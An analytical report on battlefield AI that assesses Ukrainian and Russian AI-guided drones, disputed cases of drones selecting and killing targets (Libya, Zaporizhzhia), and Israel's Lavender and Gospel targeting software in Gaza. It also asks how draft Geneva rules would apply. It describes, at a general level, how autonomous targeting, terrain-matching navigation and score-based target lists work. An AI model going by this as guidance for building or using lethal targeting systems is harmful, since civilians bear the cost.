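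| 2026 | 7 million (plan) | 95% | no share given; hits up tenfold since January |

The 2024 production figures come from CSIS, which cited then defence minister Rustem Umerov. More than 1.5 million of the two million drones were first-person-view drones. Info.sk's *Fedorov ohlásil revolúciu vo vojne* (2026) reports the 2025 figure, an estimate by Ukrainian authorities. Charter 97's *Украина задействует на передовой в два раза больше FPV-дронов, чем Россия* (2026) attributes the 2026 plan to defence ministry data published by The Times. More than 65% of the seven million drones planned, or over 4.5 million, would be first-person-view drones. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave a much higher figure of 8–9 million for that type alone in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). The ministry's figure is probably better, since the ministry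 places the orders, but both are forecasts.

By October 2026 the state's defence procurement agency had contracted for four times as many drones as in the whole of 2025, according to Delo.ua's *Агентство оборонных закупок нарастило закупки дронов на 300%* (2026). Its orders for first-person-view drones were 54% higher than in 2025. The ministry said support from foreign partners was one reason for the growth, so it had an interest in showing those partners what their money had bought.

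**Strikes.** Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, gave the lowest figure for drones' share, about 60%, in *At this stage of war, drones account for about 60%*. President Volodymyr Zelensky said at an award ceremony for drone units in January 2026 that drones made at least four in five successful strikes, according to Zimo's *Ukrajina se gotovo ekskluzivno prebacila na dronove*. His office put the number of targets hit by drones in 2025 at nearly 820,000. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) attributes the 95% figure to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister who was calling for an "Army of Robots" at the time. The three men may have counted different things, so the figures do not show a reliable trend. None of the figures separates guided drones from the rest.

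The figure of 10,000 guided drones for 2024 is the number ordered, and Forbes Ukraine reports that the state had already contracted for 3,000 others. Together they would be 0.65% of that year's drone production. Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that the true total might be much higher, but 13,000 guided drones would have made almost no difference to the overall results. If unguided drones hit 15% of the time and guided ones 75%, a guided share of 0.5% raises the average hit rate to 15.3%. People were still steering almost all of Ukraine's drones when drones became its main weapon.

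There is only a forecast for 2025. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought that year to have AI guidance, which would be about a million drones. On the same assumptions, reaching that share would have raised the average hit rate to 45%. The government had not announced a target.

The share can't be calculated from the ministry's claim of tenfold growth in 2026 either, because it depends on the starting number. Drone units hit nearly 180,000 verified targets in May 2026, according to Syrskyi in Haqqin.az's *Главком Украины об успехах операторов дронов* (2026). A tenfold rise from 500 AI-guided hits in January would bring the monthly number to 5,000, or under 3% of May's total, while the same rise from 10,000 would bring it to more than half. There are other signs of wide use. According to LB.ua, the army has more than 70 types of system that use AI and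 machine vision to hit targets, and over 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones. These counts show that many units can get the technology, but not how often they use it.

### How quickly does a new idea reach the front?

Software is the fastest to update. The engineers behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for aircraft, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new Russian drone to retrain their model, according to CSIS. They then update all the stations remotely. Guidance modules take longer because manufacturers have to adjust each kit to each type of drone, which takes between several weeks and a month for ZIR.

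Physical designs also change within weeks. The British-backed Project Octopus, which supplies Ukraine with drones that shoot down other drones, updates its design every six weeks, according to Airforce Technology's *Nearly 8,000 UxS delivered to the UK in the last 18 months*. At that rate, the design would have changed four times between the Geneva experts' two sessions of 2026. Each side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, so Ukrainian companies encrypt their guidance software to slow the Russians down.

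A countermeasure can take much longer if it requires a new machine. Russia launched about 450 fast drones, many of them jet-powered, in June 2026 and about 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data in The Straits Times' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*. Ukraine had invited manufacturers to test faster interceptors in early July, but many were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and some crashed. In mid-September, the deputy to a Ukrainian corps commander was still complaining that the army had no way to counter the fast drones.

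Equipping a whole army takes even longer. Two years passed between Ukraine's first purchase of guided drones and the first large trial that compared manufacturers using a common standard. A guidance module can therefore improve many times before most military units have one.

Ukraine has changed how it buys drones to get them sooner. In July 2025, its procurement agency began inviting bids for first-person-view drones by specifying the performance it required instead of a model name, according to LB.ua's *Агенція оборонних закупівель уперше закуповує FPV-дрони за ТТХ* (2025). A company with a better design could compete without waiting for the state to ask for its product by name. Nineteen companies had qualified in advance under framework agreements, which let the agency sign contracts faster.

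Fedorov, then defence minister, described further changes in April 2026 in Interfax-Ukraine's *В Україні випробували новий тип FPV*. The ministry had simplified the approval of new equipment and begun regular trials with Brave1. It spends 80% of its resources on products that battlefield data show to be effective and 20% on new technology. If a drone does well in a trial, the ministry immediately starts work on a contract. Fedorov didn't say how much time this saved.

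The battlefield data come partly from a points scheme. Units film their strikes, and officials award points for each one they can verify. Units exchange the points for drones, jammers and other equipment on Brave1's online marketplace, according to Gamereactor's *Ukraina sier at droner nå ødelegger over 80 % av fiendens mål*. A unit that finds an effective module can order more without waiting for a central purchase, and manufacturers quickly learn which products soldiers choose. Troops ordered more than 590,000 drones on the marketplace in the first nine months of 2026, Delo.ua reports.

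The scheme rewards any verified hit, whether a pilot or software steered the drone. If guidance raises the hit rate as much as CSIS reports, units that adopt it will earn more points per drone and can spend them on more guided drones. The scheme also gives units a reason to exaggerate their results, so it relies on video evidence.

Drone footage also helps developers train recognition software. Ukraine's defence ministry runs a platform called Avengers where approved companies can use images from the front for this purpose. The platform contains more than six million detections of objects such as tanks, artillery and infantry, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. In September 2026 the British ministry invited companies to apply for access and planned to choose up to 12 within weeks.

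## Has a drone chosen its own target and killed people?

A drone has probably chosen its own target and killed people, but nobody outside the armies involved has proved it for any particular strike. The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Older claims from Libya and Ukraine rest on two paragraphs of a UN report and on drone makers' own statements.

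### Libya, 2020

In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government launched an offensive, with Turkish help, against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described the offensive while investigating breaches of the arms embargo. The Turkish weapons included the Kargu-2, a quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes.

The panel wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It said these were uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and gave the Kargu-2 as an example of an autonomous system. It also said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

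The passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone on its own. The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapon hit which convoy. The remark about programming describes what the drones could do without a radio link, but does not show whether they had one during an attack. The passage also gives no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 strike.

The UN report mentions "significant casualties", which The Verge took to mean losses among Haftar's forces in an analysis that Rešlová reprints for law students in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. But the phrase comes straight after a reference to Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, and the rest of the sentence explains how their crews tried to avoid jamming, so the casualties were most likely missile launchers rather than people.

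Experts who read the passage in 2021 disagreed about how much it implied. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that it "heavily implies" that machine-learning software had picked targets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, thought it sensible to say the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously, but not that it had done so. He also pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute any death to one weapon.

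STM, the Turkish state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, denied the story. Its chief executive said that an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks, according to EurAsian Times. But STM had advertised the drone as having onboard machine-learning algorithms that could respond to targets such as vehicles and people. The company had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy in its advertising and a legal and political reason to play it down after the UN report, so neither statement is good evidence of what happened in Libya.

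In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu agreed that the panel had not said for certain that an unsupervised weapon killed anyone. He thought the search for a first victim was a distraction. The panel had described attacks on retreating troops. Some of them may have been wounded or trying to surrender, which would make it illegal to attack them, and Nasu wanted to know whether the software could recognise such people.

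### Two claims from Ukrainian manufacturers

In October 2023 New Scientist reported that the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter, had attacked Russian targets on a small scale without human oversight. The claim came from its manufacturer, which also said the drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military object. Recognition alone does not make a weapon autonomous, and the company did not identify a specific strike that others could examine.

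A second, more specific claim comes from the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who in June 2026 described a single test from 2024 in which quadcopters had full authority to choose and attack targets. According to a summary in Particle.news' *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test*, his side sent out ten drones in a "Terminator" mode with no live video, and a later reconnaissance flight found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck.

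If this is accurate, it is the clearest case of AI-guided drones selecting and killing people, and it came two years before Zaporizhzhia. But nobody watched the attack. Someone inferred the cause of death from what was on the ground afterwards, in a war where artillery and piloted drones kill soldiers every day. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, so he may have a commercial interest in the claim. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, because its official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a human.

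### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The New York Times published its investigation of the Zaporizhzhia strike on 24 August. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a long Romanian account of it, gives the sequence of events that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators reconstructed.

Russian operators programmed a small fixed-wing drone to fly to a petrol station in the city, which lies about 14 km from the front. Near the station, its software was supposed to search the camera image for objects it was trained to recognise and choose one to hit, most probably propane tanks. But the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old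 student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model that Russia makes in large numbers. Ukrainian air-defence experts say Russia began test flights of an AI-guided version in May. Local officials in Zaporizhzhia say Russia aimed the tests there at fuel pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and at military recruitment centres. They do not know why Russia chose these targets.

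Several press reports run together evidence from the fatal drone and from others. It looks weaker once they are separated:

| Evidence | Which drones it came from | Who has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small computer for running AI software | The 6 July attack, according to Ukrainian officials, and two drones that had failed to explode | Reporters photographed the modules in the two unexploded drones, and Nvidia recognised its product |
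| No antenna for a link to an operator | The 6 July attack and other drones, including some from before that date | Ukrainian investigators |
| No radio signals | The group of about six drones that flew together on 6 July | Ukrainian officials |
| Stored terrain images and code listing types of target | The 6 July attack, according to Ukrainian officials, and unexploded test drones | Ukrainian investigators |

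Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Independent confirmation therefore covers only the presence of Jetson Orin modules in two other Russian drones. Ukrainian officials are the only source for what was inside the fatal one. Even their statements about the 6 July attack could refer to another drone in the group, since the fatal one exploded and its electronics may not have survived well.

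### What does the evidence rule out?

If the officials are right, the missing antenna rules out a pilot at the end of the flight, and therefore ordinary terminal guidance too. But it doesn't show that the drone chose its own target. A drone without an antenna could follow a fixed route to fixed coordinates, as an aircraft's autopilot does.

The New York Times answered that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip, but a drone that cannot choose its own target might still carry one just to navigate. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian intelligence found that another Russian drone, the V2U, navigates with the same Nvidia module, the Jetson Orin. It compares live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because Ukraine jams satellite navigation so effectively. The terrain images on the recovered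 module fit that use.

The most important evidence is the drone's code, which Ukrainian investigators say they could read because the module was not encrypted. They say it shows which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks, and a weapon that flies to coordinates does not need such a list. If investigators published the code, outside engineers could check whether it selects among objects or only corrects the aim towards one that an operator had picked from a photograph. They would still have to infer that the targeting function was switched on during this flight and that the drone was heading for the tanks, because it crashed before it reached them.

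Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that if the findings about 6 July are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. She called the Nvidia module the "best evidence" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, which is a claim about a testing programme rather than this strike. Tom's Hardware and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) both left out her condition and reported the strike as the first documented case.

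Nvidia confirmed what the photographs showed but did not say what the modules did. It told Tom's Hardware that they are consumer products for students, developers and start-ups, that it did not design them for military use and that it does not sell them in Russia. The cheapest version costs $249. Many resellers sell the modules second-hand, and Nvidia says it can't track products after a sale.

The legal question of what counts as the target would remain even with better forensics. The Geneva experts' working characterisation of an autonomous weapon depends on whether people chose a specific target or only a class of targets. The Russian operators chose a specific petrol station. If the station was the target, the software only picked the point on it to hit, and the drone resembles a missile that improves its own aim. If each propane tank counts as a target, the software selected one, and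 the drone was an autonomous weapon.

I think the second reading fits the characterisation better if the operators had no particular tank in mind, but a Russian diplomat could argue for the first without disputing the facts.

On either reading, the software was searching for tanks when the drone flew into a building, and it did not select the people who died. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to follow certain objects. The case is still worrying because the deaths came from poor flying by a weapon that no one could correct or call off. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, expects Russia to learn from such errors. Residents have put up plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to try to confuse the software.

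### The V2U and the Hornet

Russia's V2U had been in combat since February 2025, more than a year before the Molniya tests, according to Tom's Hardware. Ukrainian intelligence took one apart and found a Jetson Orin computer on a Chinese circuit board. Ukrainian officials have since reported the same computer in an upgraded Shahed attack drone, the MS001, and in a cruise missile, the S-71M. Finding it in four weapons shows that Russia can obtain it, but each weapon may use it differently. Antena 3 reports that some of the V2U tests involved only last-mile targeting, so not all V2U flights belong in the same category.

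Ukraine uses the Hornet, a long-range drone, against Russian supply vehicles. In May 2026 Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, said Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough target area more than 100 miles (160 km) away and use AI to direct them onto the military targets they found. According to Teslova, who reported his remarks to the BBC, the software had been trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

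If no person confirms the targets, this is a clearer case of a drone choosing its own target than Zaporizhzhia. The crew would have specified a type of target, Russian military vehicles, and a large area, and the drone would have found the individual truck. Supply trucks have drivers, so some of these attacks would almost certainly have killed people. But in the description, Brown doesn't say whether an operator can approve or refuse a target before the drone attacks, and no one has published an examination of a particular Hornet strike.

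Mykhailo Fedorov was more direct about other tests. After losing his post as defence minister, he told the New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in recent months. He said it had attacked fuel depots and military equipment and that no civilians had died, but he did not say whether any soldiers had. Officials rarely acknowledge such tests, and his statement is hard to reconcile with Kyiv's official position unless testing a system does not count as fielding it.

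### Why do experts say full autonomy has not arrived?

Bondar's CSIS study found that fully autonomous weapons were not yet a reality on the Ukrainian battlefield. This seems to contradict much of the above mostly because the dates and definitions differ.

The study appeared in March 2025, when Russia had only just begun to use the V2U. Kokhanovskyy had not yet spoken publicly about the 2024 test, and the Molniya flights were more than a year away. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still wrote that drones with machine learning generally needed an operator to identify a target. Both assessments predate the events of 2026, so neither is evidence that those events didn't happen.

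In a study quoted in *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Bondar also set a higher standard, defining full autonomy as accomplishing goals "independently or with minimal supervision in complex and unpredictable environments". A drone that can recognise a few shapes and looks for one of them at a petrol station falls well short of that. It can still meet the Pentagon's definition, which sets no such standard for supervision or surroundings. The Institute for the Study of War applied a standard similar to Bondar's when it said that such drones could carry out pre-trained tasks but not adapt to the battlefield without human help.

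Weapons met the lower standard long before anyone put AI in a drone. The Harpy has hunted radars by itself for decades. The UN panel listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached the Libyan government's side in 2020, although the later argument was about the Kargu-2. The Verge observed that a loose enough definition would include land mines, which also go off without anyone choosing the victim. Any claim about the "first" autonomous killing therefore needs to specify the technology involved.

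The remaining differences between accounts are mostly about scale. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology expert at the University of Notre Dame, wrote on 24 September 2026 that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), she thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would be operating within the next few years. Her assessment is compatible with a handful of tests having killed people. An army can try a weapon on a few nights in one city without giving it to its ordinary units, and the public evidence on the Molniya is of trials of that kind. The Hornet may be further along, depending on what its operators do after launch.

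### Why outsiders can rarely prove autonomy

"The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. The drone has the same airframe, camera and explosive in both modes, and leaves the same crater. The modes differ in a software setting and in whether a person gives an order during the flight.

Wreckage can show a drone's capabilities, but to prove that it chose its own target, an investigator would need the settings for that flight, a record of when the software locked on to the target, and some assurance that no operator had approved the choice. The attacking army holds most of this information, if anyone recorded it. A missing antenna helps because it rules out a live operator. A drone with an antenna may still have flown its last kilometre with the link jammed or switched off, and an operator may or may not have picked the target before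 then.

Explosions also destroy evidence, so the drones investigators can examine most thoroughly are those that failed to detonate and therefore killed nobody. In Zaporizhzhia, reporters could photograph two such drones but not the one that killed people. The investigators were also lucky that the modules were not encrypted. Russia could remove that source of evidence by encrypting its software, as Ukrainian manufacturers already do.

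Witnesses from the two armies rarely make up for the missing data, because they have reasons to distort their accounts. A manufacturer may advertise autonomy to buyers but deny it to UN investigators. Exposing Russian tests wins Ukraine sympathy and perhaps tighter controls on chips, but its official position discourages it from confirming similar attacks by its own forces.

A treaty would face the same problem. The traceability provisions in the July Geneva draft would help an army reconstruct its own strikes, but they would not oblige it to show the records to anyone else, and the Convention has no inspectors who could ask for them.

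## What did Israel use in Gaza, and would a treaty on autonomous weapons cover it?

The best-documented military AI in Gaza is target-recommendation software, not drones that choose their own targets. Israel's systems propose buildings and people to attack, officers approve the strikes, and ordinary weapons carry them out. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover this software, even if officers approve its proposals with almost no review. Fortune (2024) wrote that coverage of experts' warnings about AI in war had mostly focused on "Terminator-style" weapons.

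The public knows much less about the drones. Taylor Kate Woodcock, who researches international law at the Asser Institute, told the German site netzpolitik.org that the army passed its target lists to jets, artillery, drones and ground troops (*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, 2026). Her account does not show whether an operator or software picked what the drones hit. Israeli insiders have mostly described how the army compiled its lists, not how much a drone could do by itself.

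The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) maintain that only people select and approve strikes, according to *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza* in The Times of Israel. If true, this would also rule out the use of self-targeting drones. Israeli industry makes such a drone, the Harpy, but that is not evidence that the IDF used one in Gaza.

### How did the software reportedly work?

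Most of what outsiders know comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024, draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. All of these sources were anonymous.

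The first investigation covered the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings to bomb, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It combines more intelligence data than thousands of officers could read. One former officer said that a person looks at each target before the attack but need not spend long on it. Each target's file gives the number of civilians the strike is likely to kill. Under the directive "Collateral Damage 5", officers may attack any target on file if the strike is likely to kill five or fewer civilians.

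Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army's AI-based targeting centre produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the army had once produced about 50 a year for Gaza. By the army's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or nearly 430 a day, compared with about 100 to 190 a day in its four previous major operations. The reporters suggest that the air force, which had run out of targets before, did not do so this time because of the Gospel.

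A looser definition of a target would also raise the rate, and software did not set that definition. The army classed 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets it bombed as "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. Officers who had worked on such strikes said the strikes were meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas.

Lavender recommends people. The officers' accounts give roughly this sequence:

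1. Mass surveillance supplies data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.
2. Developers feed in the records of known militants, and the software learns which features they have in common. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples for a similar machine, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phones.
3. The software gives almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant.
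4. Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.
5. An officer checks the name. For supposed junior militants, this meant only confirming that the person was a man, often by listening to his voice.
6. Tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, follow the person's location and alert a targeting officer when he enters his family home.
7. The officer marks the house, staff estimate how many civilians will die, and an aircraft bombs it, usually at night.

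Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, identifies the method in steps 2 and 3 as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers have some confirmed militants and a large population whose status is unconfirmed, so the score measures how closely a person resembles the confirmed militants. A source who worked with Lavender's data team said the developers had included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry among the confirmed militants, though he did not consider them militants. Training on such people makes the software more likely to flag others who communicate as civilians do.

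The software may also track the wrong man, because Gazans often change phones or pass them to relatives. Human Rights Watch (2024) called Lavender's ratings "problematic and risky" and questioned whether phone locations alone are accurate enough for strikes. The officers said the army sometimes bombed a house after its target had left, because nobody had checked again that he was there.

### What do 37,000 names and a 10% error rate mean?

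Three figures from the April 2024 investigation appear in almost every later account. Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer whom the reporters call B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and judged that Lavender had wrongly marked about 10% of them.

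If the 10 per cent error rate in the sample held for the longest version of the list, which had 37,000 people on it, the software would have marked 3,700 of them wrongly. If the sample had 300 people, for instance, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The threshold adds more uncertainty than the sampling. B. said that on days when targets ran short, officers attacked people with lower scores. Those people resembled known militants less closely, so more of them were probably civilians. The error rate at the peak may well have been above 10%. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to the November 2023 investigation. Even if Lavender had found all of them, about 7,000 of the 37,000 names would have belonged to other people. Some would have been in Islamic Jihad, which Lavender was also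 meant to find, but B. said that with a broad definition the list filled up with police and civil defence workers.

The check also tested only whether someone was affiliated with Hamas, which one source complained nobody had clearly defined. A man who used to belong to Hamas, or who helps it without pay, might count as a correct result and still legally be a civilian.

None of these figures is a death toll. The army may never have located a man Lavender marked, or may have decided that he was not worth a bomb. The officers did not say how many of the 37,000 it attacked, and they disagreed about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said it stopped after a week or two. Others said the army did not give blanket approval to Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war, and that the tracking of tens of thousands of people began weeks later. If the first officer is right,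 the short check applied to far fewer strikes than the headline figures suggest.

In another way, 3,700 understates the danger, because it leaves out everyone else in the house. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed each strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. In 100 such strikes, an error rate of 10% would mean ten wrong targets, while a limit of 15 would permit up to 1,500 other civilian deaths. That number is a maximum, though Rehak treats it as a likely minimum, and the actual toll depended on who was at home. Even so, a limit set by people could allow far more civilian deaths than the software's mistakes would cause.

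At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about 26 eight-hour days. If each name took an hour, 100 officers would need more than nine five-day weeks. The commander of Unit 8200 had complained in his book that people were a "bottleneck" in producing targets. Reducing the check to 20 seconds removes that bottleneck, but it also removes most of the reason for having a person do the check.

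### What does Israel say?

The IDF deny most of this. Their fullest account is *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), which they updated in October 2026. It presents the Gospel as only a tool that combines datasets and suggests which physical objects an analyst should investigate. Under the rules it describes, the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a separate operational commander decides whether to strike. The staff must weigh the expected military advantage against civilian harm for each strike, not for a whole category.

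The IDF describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about people in armed groups. It says that appearing in the database does not make someone a target, and that analysts may not rely on it alone. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. It argues that better access to intelligence makes analysts less likely to make mistakes.

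*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary in Opinio Juris, presents both the IDF's account and the officers'. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF mainly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. An army under pressure for more targets can accept a glance even when its rules require an independent examination.

The officers' account still contradicts the IDF's on two points. The officers describe a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for every junior militant, which is the kind of categorical judgement the IDF say they do not make. They also describe a score that predicts membership, which a plain database would not produce. A 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University supports the officers on the second point. In it, the serving head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants.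 He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, but stressed that people made the final decisions. He did not name Lavender, but the system he described was very like it.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, points out that the reported claims cannot be fully checked unless the IDF open their systems to inspection. The IDF had not done so when Sylvia (2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that they were using AI to expand and speed up their targeting rather than to refine it.

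### What has later reporting added?

Former senior military officials quoted in the NZ Herald said that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or from AI, which made the finding hard to judge. An internal audit also found that some of the software for processing Arabic misinterpreted important slang.

In September 2026 the filmmakers Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 Israeli military and intelligence insiders, at the Venice Film Festival. The title is a military acronym for expected civilian deaths. One speaker said Lavender had flagged up to 70,000 phone numbers, according to UA.News' *NAZA Premieres in Venice Featuring Testimony From Israeli Military Personnel*. One person can have several numbers, so this does not mean the earlier figure of 37,000 was too low. Other speakers repeated that the army could accept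 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking militant.

More people have now described the system, but their accounts do not independently confirm the first reports. Abraham did much of the original reporting, and the film builds on it, according to The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*. He says several sources support every key claim. The IDF replied that nobody can verify who the speakers are or whether they served. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called for them to be held accountable.

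Woodcock and Rehak's legal study of Lavender, published in June 2026, relies on the same journalism and on Associated Press reporting. In the interview, Woodcock also cited a figure from the arms company Elbit Systems of 850,000 real-time detections in Gaza and Lebanon between October 2023 and the end of 2025. She thought this suggested that Israel had targeted around half of the population and infrastructure. That doesn't follow, because a detection is not an approved target and a system may detect the same vehicle many times.

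### How can a person approve a strike without judging it?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and stop examining it. Even diligent, well-meaning officers can develop it. If software is right nine times out of ten, checking every name turns up nothing wrong in most files, and the effort starts to look wasteful. B. described this shift among his colleagues, who at first checked that the machine had not got confused but later relied on it and checked only the target's sex. He said he had "zero added-value" except as a stamp of approval.

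His check could not catch the errors that the officers considered most common. It would reveal that a woman was carrying a militant's phone, but not that the militant's brother was. It would also fail to rule out a police officer or a man who shared a militant's name.

Bias is only part of the explanation. The officers also say that the army told them to treat Lavender's output much like an order and did not require them to look at the raw intelligence. Training can make people more sceptical of a machine, but it won't help much if they have no time or permission to act on their doubts.

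The IDF's procedure involves an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander, but the extra approvals help catch mistakes only if the later reviewers study the evidence themselves. If they see only that a colleague has approved the name, all three approvals rest on the same score. Former officials also complained that reports did not identify AI findings, which would keep a commander from knowing which ones needed extra care.

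Some officers defended the arrangement. One argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant, so it has to accept some errors. B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point about anger, but even with the software, angry people could still set the threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths.

### Would the Geneva text cover Lavender?

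A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Lavender. The experts' characterisation of such weapons depends on whether the system determines which members of a class to attack. Lavender comes close, since officers name a class, Hamas operatives, and the software proposes the members. But a person then approves each name, another marks the house, and a crew bombs it. Woodcock says that Lavender is not an attack system and belongs to an earlier stage. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) classes it as a decision-support system, and the Lieber Institute's *Israel – Hamas 2024 Symposium – Beyond The Headlines* (2024) uses the term "nonweaponized" AI for tools of this kind.

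Lavender would fall outside the text even if it selected targets, because it does not engage them. A lawyer could argue that the software does in effect select the target when an officer approves everything, and that fairly describes the worst accounts from Gaza. If an army linked the same list to armed drones and let them attack whenever Where's Daddy? sent an alert, the combination would fall under the text, though the only legal difference could be the removal of a single 20-second approval.

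Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, criticises the outcome in *AI weapons systems are already here*. He writes that American and Russian lawyers weakened a provision on human review of AI-developed targets, and that the text still focuses on fully autonomous weapons. In his view, an algorithm was already deciding who lived and died in Gaza because the human role was nominal.

The existing duties to verify targets and weigh civilian harm still apply. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that the reported use of Lavender gravely and systematically violated these duties, while Israel says its strikes comply with them. The proposed new rules, however, would require human judgement and control over a drone that selects a truck to attack, but would not extend that requirement to software that selects 37,000 people as targets.

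That mismatch is the main argument for including target-recommendation systems. If the purpose of a treaty is to keep human judgement in decisions to kill, it makes little sense to regulate only the cases in which the machine also fires. By the officers' account, thousands died in strikes on people Lavender had marked, far more than anyone has attributed to drones that chose their own targets. Leaving the software out would also let armies easily avoid the rules by keeping a person in the process to press a button.

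The practice is spreading beyond Gaza. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) reported that critics accused Israel of using AI without human oversight to pick targets during the US-Israeli air strikes on Iran in March 2026. Their example, a bombed Tehran park called "Police Park", relied on a guess about why Israel had hit it. Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* reported that Israel used AI extensively in the same campaign.

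The first argument against including these systems in a treaty is that people are responsible for the harm. David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, people had set the wrong rules and the machines were not to blame. Specialists quoted in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* also attributed the carnage to deliberate human decisions. An army that accepts 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant can do great harm even if its analysts write the target lists by hand. Supporters of inclusion can reply that analysts could not write them nearly as fast, but a treaty that restricted the software would not change how many civilian deaths the army accepts for each target.

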